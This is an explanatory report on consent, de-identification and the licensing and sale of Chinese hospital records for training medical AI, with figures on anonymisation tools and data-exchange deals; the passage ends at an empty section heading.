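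The guidelines allow a consent waiver for old images if the person who provided the data has already signed a consent form, the images are anonymised, and the ethics committee confirms that the study meets the 2023 measures. In effect, researchers don't have to ask a second time, but the waiver doesn't cover archived hospital X-rays from patients who never signed a research form.

The guidelines do not cover research on text alone, but the subcommittee encourages researchers to combine images with medical records and genetic data. A project that trained on both the man's chest X-ray and his ward notes would have to follow the guidelines at least for the X-ray. *从原则倡导到精细指导* (2026), a Science and Technology Daily report on the guidelines, describes informed consent as the core of ethics review and quotes a radiologist who sees a move from general principles to detailed guidance.

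### Withdrawal after training

If a patient withdraws consent before training starts, the hospital can remove their record from the dataset. After training, the record has slightly changed a very large number of the model's parameters, so the developer cannot simply delete it. The guidelines do not specify what should happen to the model in that case.

Under Article 15 of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), a patient's withdrawal of consent does not invalidate processing that took place beforehand, so earlier training on the patient's record remains lawful. Article 47 requires the handler to delete the information after a withdrawal or, if deletion is technically difficult, to stop all processing except storage and security measures. The hospital and the developer should therefore remove the patient's file from their datasets and leave it out of the next training run. According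 to Conventus Law, the draft GB/T 35273 would require irrecoverable deletion from every system that stores the information, including backups.

Whether this duty covers the model depends on whether the model contains his personal information. If it can reproduce his discharge summary, there is a good argument that it does. Article 47, read literally, could then let one patient stop a hospital from using the tool, though a court would probably be reluctant to order that. If nothing about him can be recovered from the model, it contains little that could be deleted.

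The developer could also retrain the model without the file of a patient who withdraws. If a model is trained on 200,000 patients and one in a thousand withdraws each year, there will be 200 withdrawals a year, or nearly four a week, and no developer would retrain a large model that often. Retraining once a year on the remaining files is more realistic. The developer could instead divide the patients into 20 groups, train a separate model on each and combine the 20 answers. Each withdrawal would then require retraining only one model, with about a twentieth of the computation. This could work for a program that classifies X-rays, but it suits large language models badly because each would be trained on too little data and running 20 of them would be expensive.

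Anonymisation makes it harder for patients to withdraw their data. Under the imaging guidelines, a hospital that shares sensitive data with a technical team should process them so that nobody can identify the patient or restore the original. If the hospital succeeds, the developer cannot find a particular patient's scan to remove it. The hospital could keep a list linking patients to scans, but the data would then be only de-identified, not anonymised. A useful consent form would explain this and give the date after which the developer can no longer remove a scan.

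### Broad, tiered and dynamic consent

Ethicists and lawyers have proposed several alternatives to asking patients to consent to each study separately. Under broad consent, the patient agrees to a range of future research, and the institution decides which projects fit. Chen and colleagues explain that this largely replaces the individual's control with trust in the institution's governance. Under an opt-out system, the hospital may use the data unless the patient objects, which requires that patients know about the system and have a real chance to refuse. Chinese rules rely on people opting in, and Chen and colleagues consider informed opt-out new to China and think it needs further study and trials.

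Broad consent can lead to disputes when researchers interpret it too loosely. Chen and colleagues cite the case of the Havasupai, a Native American people in Arizona. In 1990 members gave blood to university researchers for genetic research on diabetes, and the researchers later used leftover samples to study mental illness and the tribe's geographical origins. The findings on origins contradicted the tribe's beliefs, and members denied that they had agreed to research on anything but diabetes. A form that allows "medical AI research" could cause a similar dispute if a developer used the notes to predict which patients would cost an insurer the most.

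Tian and Ning prefer tiered consent, with requirements that depend on the risk of the use and on which of three sensitivity levels the health information falls into. A limited authorisation could cover repeated processing for a clearly defined, low-risk use by organisations with a stable relationship. Risky uses of highly sensitive information would need explicit consent, fuller notice and continuing control.

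This would reduce the number of forms, but it might not help AI developers much. Tian and Ning say that uses such as training new models and sharing data between institutions should prompt a fresh assessment, and renewed consent where necessary. Under that approach, a developer who wants to train on ward notes from 30 hospitals would still need a new assessment.

One proposal is to combine tiered consent with dynamic consent. A patient could use an online tool to see who is using the record, change the permissions or withdraw. If a developer changed the model's purpose, the tool could ask the patient for consent again. This would work better for a person with diabetes who visits the same hospital for years than for a 68-year-old who stayed for nine days and may never use the tool.

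*Processing of personal health data in the era of “AI plus Healthcare”* (2025), an article in the *Asian Review of Political Economy*, also recommends grading consent by risk. It calls the current model of individual control ineffective and recommends interpreting purpose limitation more broadly, as long as reuse stays within patients' reasonable expectations and its risks are controlled. Developers would gain more from this broader interpretation than from graded consent alone, but much would depend on who decides what patients reasonably expect.

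### Cost and selection bias

Tian and Ning acknowledge that asking for separate consent at every data access or model update would be expensive and would slow research. If a hospital spent five minutes contacting each of 100,000 former patients, the work would take about 8,300 hours, or four years for one full-time employee. The hospital would be unable to reach some patients because they had changed their telephone numbers or died.

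The patients who agree may also differ from those who do not. Let $m$ be the true death rate among pneumonia patients, $c_d$ the share of files of patients who died for which the hospital gets permission, and $c_s$ the same share for survivors. The death rate in the dataset is then

$$m' = \frac{m\,c_d}{m\,c_d + (1-m)\,c_s}$$

If 10% of pneumonia patients die, and a hospital gets permission to use 20% of their files and 70% of the survivors' files, the death rate in the dataset is $0.02/(0.02+0.63)$, or about 3%. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible because bereaved families are harder to reach than survivors. A model trained on these files would tend to underestimate the danger of pneumonia. Testing it on other files released with permission would not reveal the error, because deaths would be underrepresented there too.

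Chen and colleagues note that registries of infectious diseases, cancers and newborn metabolic disorders have little selection bias, because the law requires them to cover the whole population. For hospital data limited to patients who consented, this bias can be partly addressed by publishing summary figures for everyone treated, such as age, sex and death rate, so that outsiders can see how far the consenting group differs. Such figures reveal little about any one patient when the groups are large.

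The case for reform still lacks evidence about what patients want. Tian and Ning argue from legal texts and do not report a survey of Chinese patients, so their analysis cannot show how many would refuse a clear request to train a model on their records, or whether they would object more to a company using them than to a hospital doing so.

### A law for health information

Tian and Ning mainly propose a Personal Health Information Protection Law. It would define health information with a general test and a list of examples, and set out when hospitals may process that information without consent for care, medical research and public health. Each exception would have its own conditions and safeguards. A research exception would directly address the gap in Article 13, including for patients who have died or moved away, where a better consent form cannot help.

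The objection is that patients would lose their veto, and most would never learn of the studies that used their files. Protecting them would then depend largely on the ethics committees. Under the 2023 measures nobody may interfere with a committee's decisions, but the hospital sets up the committee, funds it and can change its members. The hospital may also want the income or publications that a data project would bring. If committee approval is to replace the patient's signature, there is a strong case for having a hospital's data projects reviewed by outsiders, perhaps the provincial expert committees that already help health departments supervise ethics review.

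## Removing identifiers from Chinese clinical notes

The discharge summary of the man with pneumonia, here given an invented name, might begin: "Gao Feng, male, 68, retired bus driver, of Room 502, Building 3, Xuhui District, came to us from Xuhui Central Hospital on 3 March 2025. Fever began two days after his granddaughter's wedding in Suzhou." Before a developer trains a model on the note, the hospital has to remove the details that could identify him and keep the ones that describe his illness.

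The hospital lists the identifiers it must remove, finds them in the text, masks or changes them, and has people check a sample of the output.

### What to remove and what to put in its place

The usual starting point is the American health privacy rule, which names 18 kinds of identifier. According to *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, a 2008 paper on an early rule-based tool, these include full or partial names, places smaller than a state, every part of a date except the year, ages over 89 and medical record numbers. The PIPL has no such list. Chinese rules have often cited the American list, according to *Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Patients’ Data in China*, a 2020 study that was among the first to measure how well that list protects Chinese patients.

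Projects adapt the list to their purpose. *MedRealMM* (2026), a dataset of Chinese online consultations, masks names, hospitals, full dates and any place smaller than a city, but keeps age, sex and the duration of symptoms. *MentalHospital* (2026), a test environment for psychiatric AI, instructs a language model to remove names, schools and places but keep every mention of time. A date such as 3 March would therefore be removed from the summary under the *MedRealMM* rules but kept under the *MentalHospital* rules.

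Once the software has found an identifier, the hospital can treat it in three ways:

| Original | Mask | Stand-in | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao Feng | [NAME] | Li Qiang | the patient |
| 3 March 2025 | [DATE] | 14 February 2025 | early 2025 |
| Room 502, Building 3, Xuhui District | [ADDRESS] | an invented address | Shanghai |
| retired bus driver | [OCCUPATION] | retired postman | retired |

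Replacing identifiers with masks is simplest, but it makes the text unlike the notes that the finished model will have to read. Replacing them with invented details keeps the sentences natural. It also gives some protection when the software misses something, because a real name is harder to spot among invented names than among masks.

Stand-ins have to be consistent within a patient's record. In *Decoding the hallmarks of GLP-1RA weight-loss super-responders*, an American study of weight-loss drugs, the data team moved all of a patient's dates back by the same random number of days, between 1 and 31. If the hospital moves Gao Feng's dates back by 17 days, his record shows him arriving on 14 February and leaving on 23 February, still a nine-day stay. As with the day counts in the Beijing draft, a single known date can reveal all the real dates, for example if the note says that the patient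 fell ill "on New Year's Eve".

### Why Chinese notes are harder to search

Spaces and capital letters make it much easier for software to find names in English text. *An Efficient Method for Deidentifying Protected Health Information* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that Chinese has neither, and that many Chinese words can serve as several parts of speech. Without spaces, software must work out where each word begins. In a textbook example, a program can split 南京市长江大桥 ("Nanjing Yangtze River Bridge") into "Nanjing mayor Jiang Daqiao", a person who does not exist.

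Many Chinese names are also everyday words. The name Gao Feng (高峰), for example, means "peak", which doctors use for the highest point of a fever. A program that deletes every match from a list of names would delete references to a fever's peak, while one that skips common words would leave in the name of a patient called Gao Feng.

Doctors also shorten hospital names. "Xiehe" can mean Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing or a hospital in Wuhan or Fuzhou. People in Beijing call the Chinese army's general hospital "301", so "transferred from 301" could refer to a hospital or to a room.

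Addresses are hard to mask because they run from the province down to the room number without separators, and a hospital's name may itself start with an address. The full name of the hospital that sent Gao Feng begins with "Shanghai City Xuhui District". A program that can give each character only one label has to label these characters as either a place or an organisation. If it labels them as a place and masks only the district, the words "Central Hospital" remain.

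Numbers are easier to find than other kinds of identifier. A simple rule can tell a Chinese identity number from most other long numbers because its 18 characters encode a region, a date of birth, a serial number and a check character calculated from the other 17.

### Rules, trained taggers and prompted models

There are three main ways to find identifiers. Rules match fixed patterns and entries in lists of names or places. A tagger is a model trained on notes in which people have marked the identifiers. It labels each character as the start of a name, the continuation of a name, part of a date, or not an identifier. The hospital can also prompt a larger language model without training it, by describing the task in plain words, often with a few examples.

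Researchers compare these methods by precision and recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{identifiers correctly flagged}}{\text{everything flagged}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{identifiers correctly flagged}}{\text{all identifiers in the text}}$$

A tool with low recall leaves patients' identifiers in the notes, while one with low precision removes too much ordinary text. Accuracy is a misleading measure because identifiers make up a small share of the words. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) tested Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, on Canadian referral letters. Presidio classified 82% of the words correctly, but only 17% of the words it removed were sensitive.

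Wang and colleagues trained a tagger to find identifiers in records from hospitals in Chongqing and reached a precision of 98.7% and a recall of 99.13%. Recall was highest for people's names (99.68%) and lowest for places (97.14%, or 102 of 105). These scores are excellent, but the training and test notes came from the same hospitals, and people marked only about a tenth of the notes from scratch. A model marked the rest and people corrected it, so they may have missed some of the identifiers that the model missed. With a tenth of the original training data, recall fell to 95.26% and precision to 91.33%.

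Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, compared all three approaches on English discharge summaries. They filled the gaps in already cleaned notes with invented American identifiers, and then repeated the test with Mandarin-style names, addresses and telephone numbers, still in English notes:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Words per second | Recall, Mandarin-style identifiers |
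|---|---|---|---|---|
| pyDeid (rules) | 67% | 68% | 4,490 | 58% |
| BERT (small trained tagger) | 99% | 99% | 2,048 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (language model trained as a tagger) | 96% | 95% | 443 | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (prompted) | 75% | 97% | 10 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (prompted) | 80% | 97% | 8 | not tested |

The trained taggers did best on the kind of identifier they had trained on and lost much of their recall on unfamiliar ones. The large prompted model lost almost no recall, but it removed more ordinary text and was about 200 times slower than BERT. Training on more varied names largely solves the problem. BERT trained on several other naming styles, but not on Mandarin ones, had 99.3% recall on the Mandarin-style identifiers. A hospital in Xinjiang or Tibet, where many patients have names unlike those in Chongqing, would be wise to test a tagger on its own notes first.

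Burkin (2026) combined the methods in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* and tested each part separately on English nursing notes. Pattern rules alone found 25.7% of the identifiers, a trained tagger found 87.0%, and a language model small enough to run on one graphics card found 95.6%. The tagger and the language model together found 98.7%, largely because the tagger caught place names that the language model had missed. However, precision fell from 87.6% to 57.1% with the combination.

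Speed limits which models a hospital can use. In tests by Zambare and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B took about 163 seconds per note, so processing four million such notes on their two graphics processors would take some 20 years. BERT would take about a month. Burkin's language model took about 0.4 seconds per short nursing note, so the speed gap is closing.

Some hospitals have no graphics processors to spare. In *Practice and Performance of Large Language Models in Medical Data Desensitization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran four open models on an ordinary virtual server inside Peking University Cancer Hospital, so no note had to leave the hospital. They used the same prompt to have each model find 12 kinds of sensitive term in five kinds of document, and separate software then replaced the terms. Google's Gemma2 did best overall, followed by Llama3, Qwen2 and Mistral. The ranking reflects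 both speed and recognition, so it doesn't prove that Gemma2 reads Chinese better than Qwen2, a Chinese model.

Each document took between 52 and 123 seconds, so one server could process roughly 700 to 1,650 documents a day. That rate is enough for a research project on one disease but far too slow for a large hospital's archive.

### The Peking Union study

*Privacy Protection for Chinese Electronic Medical Records Using Large Language Models* (Gong, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger archive, held by Peking Union Medical College Hospital. The archive contains 4 million texts on about 160,000 patients with selected diseases from 2012 to 2025, in 13 document types, from ward-round notes to death certificates. The team drew 10,000 texts at random, used 8,000 to develop and check its prompts, and kept 2,000 for the final test.

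The team used Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, without training it further. They prompted it to mark seven categories: names, addresses, contact details, identity numbers, hospital names, sexually transmitted diseases and information about pregnancy. For the first four, the prompt included a few worked examples. For the other three, software first looked up related entries in a dictionary, including hospital abbreviations, and added them to the prompt. The team refined a prompt for each category, then merged them into one that takes the model through the categories in turn.

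On the 2,000 test texts, average precision was 97% and average recall was 95%. The method did clearly better on names and other basic details than on the two medical categories, so its results for names are better than these averages.

Gong and colleagues offer weak evidence that their scores are a substantial advance on earlier taggers. They cite an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 86.17% from a 2016 tagger that its developers had tested on general English text. The Chongqing tagger, whose recall was four points higher, is a closer comparison, though its notes and categories also differ. Gong's team acknowledges that its study covers only one hospital. Mengchun Gong, the first author, works for the company Digital Health China Technologies.

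The Peking Union method's list of categories is a bigger limitation than its scores, because it omits dates, occupations and medical record numbers. In the Chongqing data, 5,046 of the 9,686 labelled items were dates. Even if the method worked perfectly on Gao Feng's summary, a reader would still learn that a 68-year-old retired bus driver arrived on 3 March, shortly after his granddaughter's wedding. A neighbour could probably recognise him from these details, which are the indirect identifiers that k-anonymity is meant to control in tables.

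Occupations are easy to overlook and hard to detect. Gunay, Keles and Hizlan (2026) report in *Large language models-in-the-loop* that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, had an F1 score of 0.58 for occupations in English notes, compared with 0.90 for their own small tagger. The three did not test Chinese, and Gunay and Hizlan work for a company that develops such taggers.

In the second half of the study, the model graded how sensitive the marked items were. Names, identity numbers, contact details and hospital names always received the top grade. For addresses, the model distinguished street or house numbers from districts. It sorted diseases and pregnancy information into three grades, with HIV, syphilis and abortion at the top, herpes in the middle, and hepatitis B or marital status at the bottom. Precision averaged 95% and recall 90%.

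Grading makes sense for diagnoses because, unlike identifiers, they may be needed to train a model. A model for obstetrics needs to know about earlier miscarriages, while a model for knee surgery can usually do without them, so the hospital can set a different cut-off for each project. But the boundaries between grades are not sharp, and the two experts who supplied the reference grades sometimes disagreed. In those cases, the team used the lower grade to keep more data usable. This was the wrong choice for patients, because details that one expert considered highly sensitive were recorded as less sensitive.

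### What 95% recall means for one patient

If a tool finds each identifier with probability $r$, and misses are independent, it removes all $n$ identifiers from a note with probability $r^n$. At 95% recall, the probability of removing all five identifiers from a note is $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, so about 23% of such notes would still contain at least one. In an archive of 4 million such notes, about 900,000 would still contain an identifier.

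Misses are not independent, since a tool that overlooks an unusual name tends to overlook it every time. With five identifiers a note and 95% recall, between 75% and 95% of notes would have every identifier removed. The share is 75% if no note has more than one miss, and 95% if the tool misses all five identifiers in each note where it misses any. Clustering would therefore expose fewer patients, but leave more identifiers in each of their notes.

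A developer who wants complete histories receives many notes for each patient. Suppose Gao Feng's nine-day stay produced 12 documents with five identifiers each. If each identifier has an independent 95% chance of being removed, the chance that all 60 are removed is $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%. At the Chongqing tagger's 99.13%, it would be about 59%.

These figures count all misses equally, although leaking an identity number does far more harm than leaking a radiologist's surname. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, labelled 3,650 radiology and pathology reports from a British hospital group and found 6,901 names, of which only 31 belonged to patients or relatives. A tool could miss all 31 and still score above 99% on names. Peking Union's name category also includes staff. To know how well it protects patients,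 a hospital should therefore measure recall on patients' names separately.

### Over-removal and invented text

A tool can easily raise its recall by removing more text. Kuo and colleagues tested four specialised tools and five general language models. Llama-3-8B, a small model, found 99% of the identifiers, but its precision was 7.7%, so about twelve of every thirteen words it removed were ordinary text, including diagnoses and symptoms. Microsoft's specialised service was the most balanced, with a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 95.0%.

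Aghakasiri and colleagues studied how such errors affect clinical information. For each tool, a physician and a computer scientist reviewed 500 changes that the tool should not have made. When Llama 3.3 cleaned American discharge summaries, 252 of the 500 affected clinically relevant information, such as a drug, a test result or part of the patient's history, and physicians rated 195 of those as serious. On the Canadian referral letters, the figures were 89 and 67. Deidentify, an older program that combines a tagger with rules, removed relevant information more often, in 444 of 500 cases on the American notes.

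A model trained on notes damaged by identifier removal may learn less about drugs and test results, and nobody will be able to tell which sentence caused the problem. Automatic checks help only a little. One existing measure compares the disease codes that software assigns to a note before and after identifiers are removed. Its scores hardly matched the experts' judgments, partly because deleting a patient's family history or job usually doesn't change the codes.

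Burkin's final test shows that a hospital must choose between removing more identifiers and keeping more ordinary text. With a setting that favours recall, the tool missed 10 of 889 identifiers in the nursing notes, but nearly half of what it removed was ordinary text. With a setting that favours precision, it missed about 31, but only about a sixth of what it removed was ordinary text. The second setting is easier to defend when approved users read the notes in a closed environment with other safeguards. Missing about 21 more identifiers to keep more ordinary text is hard to justify when the notes leave the hospital.

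Generative models can also add text. In the tests by Kuo and colleagues, Google's Gemma-7B invented an injury from a month earlier and added treatment recommendations. GPT-4, a larger model, did neither. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much more reliable, but an invented injury in a training set is hard to spot because it reads like any other sentence.

Good design removes most of this risk. Burkin's software asks the model only for a list of identifiers, finds each one in the original note and ignores anything that isn't there. The cancer hospital's system also uses the model only to name the terms. At Peking Union, the model returns the whole text with marks around the sensitive parts, so it could alter a word. The hospital could catch this by removing the marks and rejecting any note that no longer matches the original.

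### What human review adds

People remove identifiers more accurately than most software, but they still miss some. In the British study, a single clinician found 98.6% of the identifiers, and 96.7% of the words the clinician removed were real identifiers. Whenever two clinicians differed, one had overlooked a word, and they always agreed once both had seen it. A second reader therefore helps a lot. Recall scores above about 99% deserve some caution, because the people who wrote the answer key may also have missed a few identifiers.

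Time limits how many notes people can review by hand. Zambare and colleagues cite an American measurement of about 87 seconds to remove identifiers from one note manually. At that speed, 4 million notes would take one person almost 50 years of full-time work, but 10,000 notes would take about six weeks. Full manual review is realistic for the small sets that developers use for fine-tuning or testing, and for notes on which two tools disagree. Gong and colleagues also recommend manual review for now, because their method still removes too much in some places and too little in others.

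A hospital can audit a sample of its de-identified notes for identifiers that were missed. *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026) describes a typical procedure for a collection of Chinese medical queries and web pages. A local language model masked the identifiers, and a rule-based search checked the result for leftover digits and keywords. People then checked 1% of the data and found nothing that could identify anyone.

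If checkers read $n$ random documents and find no leak, the true share $p$ of leaky documents could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence, from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$). After a clean 1% sample, a collection could therefore still contain around 300 leaky documents, whether it holds 10,000 documents or 4 million. That is less than 0.01% of 4 million but 3% of 10,000, so small collections need a larger percentage sampled. The calculation assumes that the checkers miss nothing. A hospital with many types of document should sample each type separately, since a random 1% may include hardly any death certificates.

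Having a language model check its own work can make de-identification worse. When Burkin asked the model to review the identifiers it had found, the model discarded about a quarter of the real ones. Recall fell from 95.7% to 71.1%, while precision rose by only 3.3 points. Review worked much better when the model checked only the separate tagger's findings and skipped place names. Precision then rose by 11.9 points and recall hardly changed.

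A human reviewer can also catch identifying details that no list covers, such as a wedding in Suzhou, and change them to something general like "a family event". The note stays just as useful to the developer, but reviewers will do this only if the hospital asks them to.

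## Who may license hospital records, and on what terms

Removing Gao Feng's name from his discharge summary does not settle who may give it to a developer. Chinese law does not assign ownership of a medical record to anyone. The Civil Code requires the hospital to keep the file and lets Gao read and copy it, and the PIPL gives him further rights over the information, including deletion in some cases. The Civil Code leaves the protection of data as property to other laws, and legislators have not yet passed one that settles ownership.

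### Rights to hold, use and market data

In December 2022 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, published a policy that divides control over data into three rights without assigning ownership: the rights to hold data, to process and use them, and to market products made from them. A CCTV News report, *数据也有“身份证”了* (2026), gives the example of a carmaker, which has all three rights over the production data it lawfully collects. If it lets a bank use the data to assess a loan, the bank gains a right of use, and if it lets a broker sell the data, the broker gains a right to market them. Many parties can have a right of use at once, because using one copy of the data does not use up another.

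A hospital could let a developer use its pneumonia files to train one model but keep the right to market them, so the developer could not resell them. It could also let a data company look for buyers. But the hospital cannot grant rights it does not have, and under the 2022 policy, organisations should hold and use data containing personal information only within the scope of the person's authorisation. The three rights therefore do not replace the legal ground that the PIPL requires for an identifiable file.

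Hospitals have been able to register the three rights nationally since September 2026. The National Data Administration chose the Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen data exchanges as the first registrars, according to People's Daily's *全国统一的数据产权登记制度正式实施* (2026). A registrar checks that the description of the data is accurate, the source is lawful and the rights are clear, as Xinhua explains in *推动数据产权制度落地* (2026). It then publishes the result for five working days so that others can object, and issues a certificate that is usually valid for five years. The holder can show the certificate to buyers, banks or investors. Some of the first 56 certificates were in health care.

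Registration certificates do more to reassure buyers than to protect patients. Registrars still lack detailed review standards for derived data, meaning data made from other data, and People's Daily reports a shortage of reviewers who understand both law and data technology. Beijing's Fuxing Hospital obtained one of the new certificates in July 2026 for a dataset on endometrial polyps, according to Beijing News' *复兴医院、肛肠医院专病数据集获北数所数据产权登记证* (2026). A woman who had polyps removed there could hardly tell from the dataset's title whether it included her records, even if she checked the register at the right time.

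The national register is also meant to replace separate regional ones. In Jiangsu province, 98 organisations have registered 249 health datasets as "data intellectual property", according to Yangtse Evening Post's report on a Jiangsu health data event (2026). Fujian Provincial Hospital registered five disease databases as "data assets" with Fujian's exchange.

### A research agreement with a developer

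The most direct way to license hospital records is through a contract between the hospital and the developer. The hospital's ethics committee reviews the project, and the hospital's managers and lawyers negotiate the terms. No outside body has to approve the contract itself.

The law sets some of the terms on which a hospital may share records with an AI developer. If the developer only processes records on the hospital's behalf, Article 21 of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) requires the two to agree on the purpose, period, method, types of information and protective measures. The developer may not go beyond the agreed purpose or pass the work to another company without the hospital's consent, and it must return or delete the information when the contract ends. A developer that trains its own product is a separate handler, so the PIPL's rule on patient consent for sharing records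 applies. Since January 2025, national regulations on network data have also required the hospital to supervise the recipient and keep a record of the transfer for at least three years.

These rules leave much of what matters in AI to the contract. According to Yicai's *医疗数据“可信空间”如何落地？* (2026), Wang Rui, chief information officer of the Chinese company SenseTime Medical, says hospitals will open their data only if the user explains where the data come from, the limits on their use, what it will train, how it will manage intermediate products and which results may leave. Intermediate products could include labelled copies of notes or a half-trained model. A careful contract for Gao Feng's file would name the model and forbid any attempt to re-identify patients or any transfer to the developer's affiliates. It would also specify who destroys the copies and whether the developer may sell the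 finished model to other hospitals.

Payment can be a licence fee, a share in the resulting patents or use of the finished tool. At the Jiangsu event in August 2026, Jiangsu Cancer Hospital signed a letter of intent with Yangtze River Pharmaceutical for research on pain relief around cancer surgery, and Changzhou No. 2 People's Hospital signed one with the company Tuodao Medical. The Changzhou hospital had already completed two deals, according to Yangtse Evening Post (2026). One was for a dataset on probiotics for children who had pneumonia with diarrhoea. The other was for CT images of anatomical specimens with the bones outlined, for training the planning software of orthopaedic robots. The hospital has kept fully structured records since 2018, so a company could use its data without much further work. The newspaper gives no prices.

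Disputes over who owns the results can hold up such agreements. The Beijing Municipal Health Commission's *From Laying a Solid Foundation to Empowerment and Efficiency Enhancement* (2026) lists data rights and intellectual property among the long-standing obstacles to cooperation between hospitals and companies. A hospital can argue that its doctors wrote the summaries the model learned from, and the developer can reply that those summaries had little commercial value before it trained a model on them.

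### Authorised operation

Under authorised operation, a public body chooses an operator to develop and supply the body's data on set conditions. AI developers then deal with the operator instead of negotiating with each hospital. This suits developers who want a patient's whole medical history, since the operator can draw on records from many institutions.

Shanghai has gone furthest among the cities whose arrangements are well described. Yicai's *上海医疗数据从汇聚走向运营* (2026) reports that the city's health commission and other agencies have pooled more than 140 billion data entries from over 400 public medical institutions. By October 2026, 41 developers had connected to the city's health data laboratory, which had delivered 18 products for commercial insurers. Guangzhou's health commission is building a similar platform with a local technology company, according to Lin's *China's Guangzhou Releases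 Early Results of Healthcare Data-Sharing Push* (2025).

The developer of each Shanghai project must work inside a trusted data space, where approved parties compute on data without taking copies. Outside ethics experts assess whether the project is scientifically sound, safe and reasonable in its use of data. Before anything leaves the space, reviewers check that it matches the developer's application. Developers may take out scores, statistical reports and disease labels, but not the records themselves. They may also let customers query a service that runs inside the space.

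These limits are much easier to enforce than a contractual promise because the developer never has a copy to resell. But trained models are not on the list of things that may leave, so a company that wanted to install its language model on the computers of hospitals elsewhere would apparently need a further agreement. An insurer that wants a risk score can get it under the existing terms.

Payment terms remain unsettled. Hospitals must clean the data and carry the legal risk without yet knowing what share of the income they will get. Developers complain that they pay for masking and computing before they know what they can charge. Shanghai's next steps include a formula for dividing the income and a framework that would protect hospitals from blame if they follow the rules when supplying data, which may matter more to hospital directors than the money.

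### Sale on a data exchange

In an exchange sale, the hospital packages its records as a product, and a state-backed exchange reviews the product's legality, registers it and lists it for buyers, according to Caixin (2026). The Beijing exchange's 2023 trial rules require data to be cleaned, de-identified and anonymised before it can be listed. Sellers are also expected to track how recipients use the data and to guard against re-identification. The buyer pays the seller, which is not always the hospital. In April 2026, Xi'an Youjun Medical Information, a private company, listed more than 70 datasets from a Xi'an hospital on the Guiyang exchange.

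Most of what the public knows about prices comes from Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, especially *Chinese Hospitals Are Selling Patient Data to Fuel the AI Boom* (2026). These are the best-documented sales:

| Hospital | Data | Buyer or stated use | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Affiliated Hospital of Shandong First Medical University | Over 1,000 histories of patients with liver failure who needed a transplant | Shandong Shanke Zhixin Technology, for a diagnostic model | 30,000 yuan |
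| Xuanwu Hospital, Beijing | 2,550 records of carotid artery stents | Development of medical devices | Not reported |
| Minqing County General Hospital, Fujian | Neurology, cardiology and geriatrics database | Not reported | Over 450,000 yuan |
| Beijing Tongren Hospital | Eye data | Bayer and Jiangsu Hengrui, for drug research | Undisclosed |
| Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital | Liver cancer patients treated with yttrium-90, a radioactive element | Grand Pharma | Undisclosed |

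The Shandong buyer paid less than 30 yuan (about four dollars) per patient. According to Caixin, the company had been training a model on open data that contained too few unusual cases, and the model raised too many false alarms. The records of a thousand severely ill patients were therefore more useful to it than their number suggests.

Minqing, a county hospital, received at least 15 times as much as the university hospital in Shandong. The number of patients in its database is not public, so nobody can compare the price per record. Tongren's database is far larger than either. It covers about 100,000 people and includes 188,000 photographs of the back of the eye and 3.5 million retinal scans, according to Chen Meiling's *Beijing Tongren Hospital sells data for drug R&D* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether the known deals set a going rate for patient records.

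Hospitals and local newspapers often call these deals firsts, which makes the record less clear. Fujian Health News' *省立医院实现五大专病数据资产全覆盖* (2026) calls Fujian Provincial Hospital's sale of a diabetes dataset the first in the province to turn medical data into income, although Caixin dates Minqing's deal to January 2025. A public list of completed sales, with buyers and prices, would settle such questions.

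Officials are pushing for more sales of medical data. In 2024 the National Data Administration and 16 other agencies began a three-year plan to commercialise data in 12 sectors, including health care. Wenzhou, a city in Zhejiang province, has set targets of 45 medical data listings and 10 transactions by the end of 2026. Even if the city meets both targets, more than three-quarters of the listings could still lack a buyer. Transaction targets also reward hospitals for completing sales, whether or not the data prove useful.

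These sums are small compared with the rest of the data trade. The Beijing exchange had recorded nearly 10 billion yuan in transactions of all kinds by the end of 2024, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing International Data Exchange Records Nearly CNY 10 Billion in Registered Transactions* (2025). Minqing's sale would be about 0.005% of that. The research firm iResearch forecast that China's health data market would reach 130.3 billion yuan in 2026, but that figure includes collecting, storing, securing and analysing data, so most of it may have nothing to do with selling records.

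### Why raw records sell badly

Unprocessed records are cheap because the buyer would have to do most of the work of preparing them. An industry insider quoted by Caixin compared them to half-finished flats that nobody will buy. Shao Weijun, deputy director of the information centre at Shanghai's Renji Hospital, says a large general hospital runs more than a hundred separate systems. Its data are vast but scattered, and it can offer very little of them to drug companies and AI developers.

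If each of the 1,000 Shandong patients had 12 documents, and a person took 87 seconds to remove the identifiers from each document, the American figure given earlier, the work would take 290 hours. At an assumed wage of 50 yuan an hour, it would cost 14,500 yuan, nearly half the sale price, not including the cost of correcting dates, labelling scans or paying lawyers. Software reduces this cost, but the hospital still has to buy it and check its output.

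Ni Lin, a drug development veteran who heads the Shanghai company Lingzai Technology, says standard data products rarely fit drug research because its needs are so specific. A firm testing a stent wants to know what happened to the artery a year later, and a hospital that never recorded this cannot add it afterwards. Ni suggests starting with simpler uses, such as finding patients for trials.

Buyers also find it hard to judge data before paying for them. A short sample may look tidy while the rest has missing values, but a seller who shows the whole dataset has already handed over the product. Buyers may also worry that the hospital had no right to sell the data. The national certificates address that worry but not quality. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, promised in July 2026 to speed up national standards on the format, quality and labelling of datasets.

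### The October 2025 opinions and what followed

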